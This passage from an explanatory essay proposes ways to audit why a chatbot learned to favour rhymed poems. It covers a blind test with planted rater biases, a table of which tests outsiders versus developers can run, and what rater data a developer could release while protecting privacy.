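Researchers could test rater audits on four models built from the same base. For the first, simulated raters choose rhymed poems 60% of the time. For the second, the raters are neutral but nearly all the example answers rhyme. For the third, an AI judge that likes rhyme supplies the labels. The fourth has neutral raters, varied examples and no planted cause. The researchers adjust training so that the first three models all rhyme in about 75% of their poems, so that the auditor can't guess the cause from the output. The auditor then gets the checkpoints, the reward models and the preference data, with the sources of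 the labels removed, and has to match each model to its cause. Guessing would get one in four right on average, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with several sets of models before trusting a good score.

Planted tastes are probably simpler than real ones, because simulated raters with a fixed 60% preference don't get tired, change their minds or copy a chatbot's answer. An audit that fails on planted tastes isn't worth running on real data, but success doesn't show that it would work there.

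### Who can run the tests, and with which records

Outsiders can do part of every test, but with commercial chatbots they usually lack the evidence that would connect a habit to particular raters.

| Test | What outsiders can do now | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Compare stages of open models | The base and supervised copies of a closed model |
| Reward model | Score the 400 pairs with public reward models | Scores from the model that trained the chatbot |
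| Blind judging | Hire readers, poets and new raters | The original raters and their instructions |
| Raters' leans and retraining | Study general datasets that identify raters, such as MultiPref | The rater behind each choice, and the computing power to retrain |
| Search for features | Run all three tools on public datasets | The choices that trained the chatbot |
| Certainty | Question any available chatbot repeatedly | The raters' individual votes, before any merging |

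The blind judging is the best place for outsiders to start. The free-verse pairs require writers and readers but no cooperation from a company. Once the pairs are published, anyone could use them to test a new reward model in an afternoon. Outsiders could also run the first two tests on an open model, but they usually couldn't trace a habit to particular raters, because few public preference datasets identify who made each choice.

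A developer wouldn't have to publish everything to make a full audit possible. For each comparison, the auditor needs the prompt, both responses, their order of appearance, the choice (including ties), and whether a person or a model made it. The auditor also needs a code identifying the rater, the date, the time taken and the version of the instructions in force. A developer could repeat one comparison in 50 in future collections to allow checks on consistency.

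Rater codes raise a fair privacy objection, because measuring a rater's lean also produces a profile of that worker. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the codes and the estimates as personal data. A company could keep the records on its own computers and let an outside auditor run agreed programs there. It could also give the auditor reward scores for the 400 pairs without releasing the reward model.

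An audit of rhyme alone could use far less data. For each anonymous rater, the developer could publish the number of comparisons in which exactly one poem rhymed and the number in which that poem won, without any prompts or responses. These counts would show how strongly the raters as a group favoured the rhymed poem and how much they differed. They wouldn't show whether the winning poems were also better in other ways, so the audit would still need the matched pairs.
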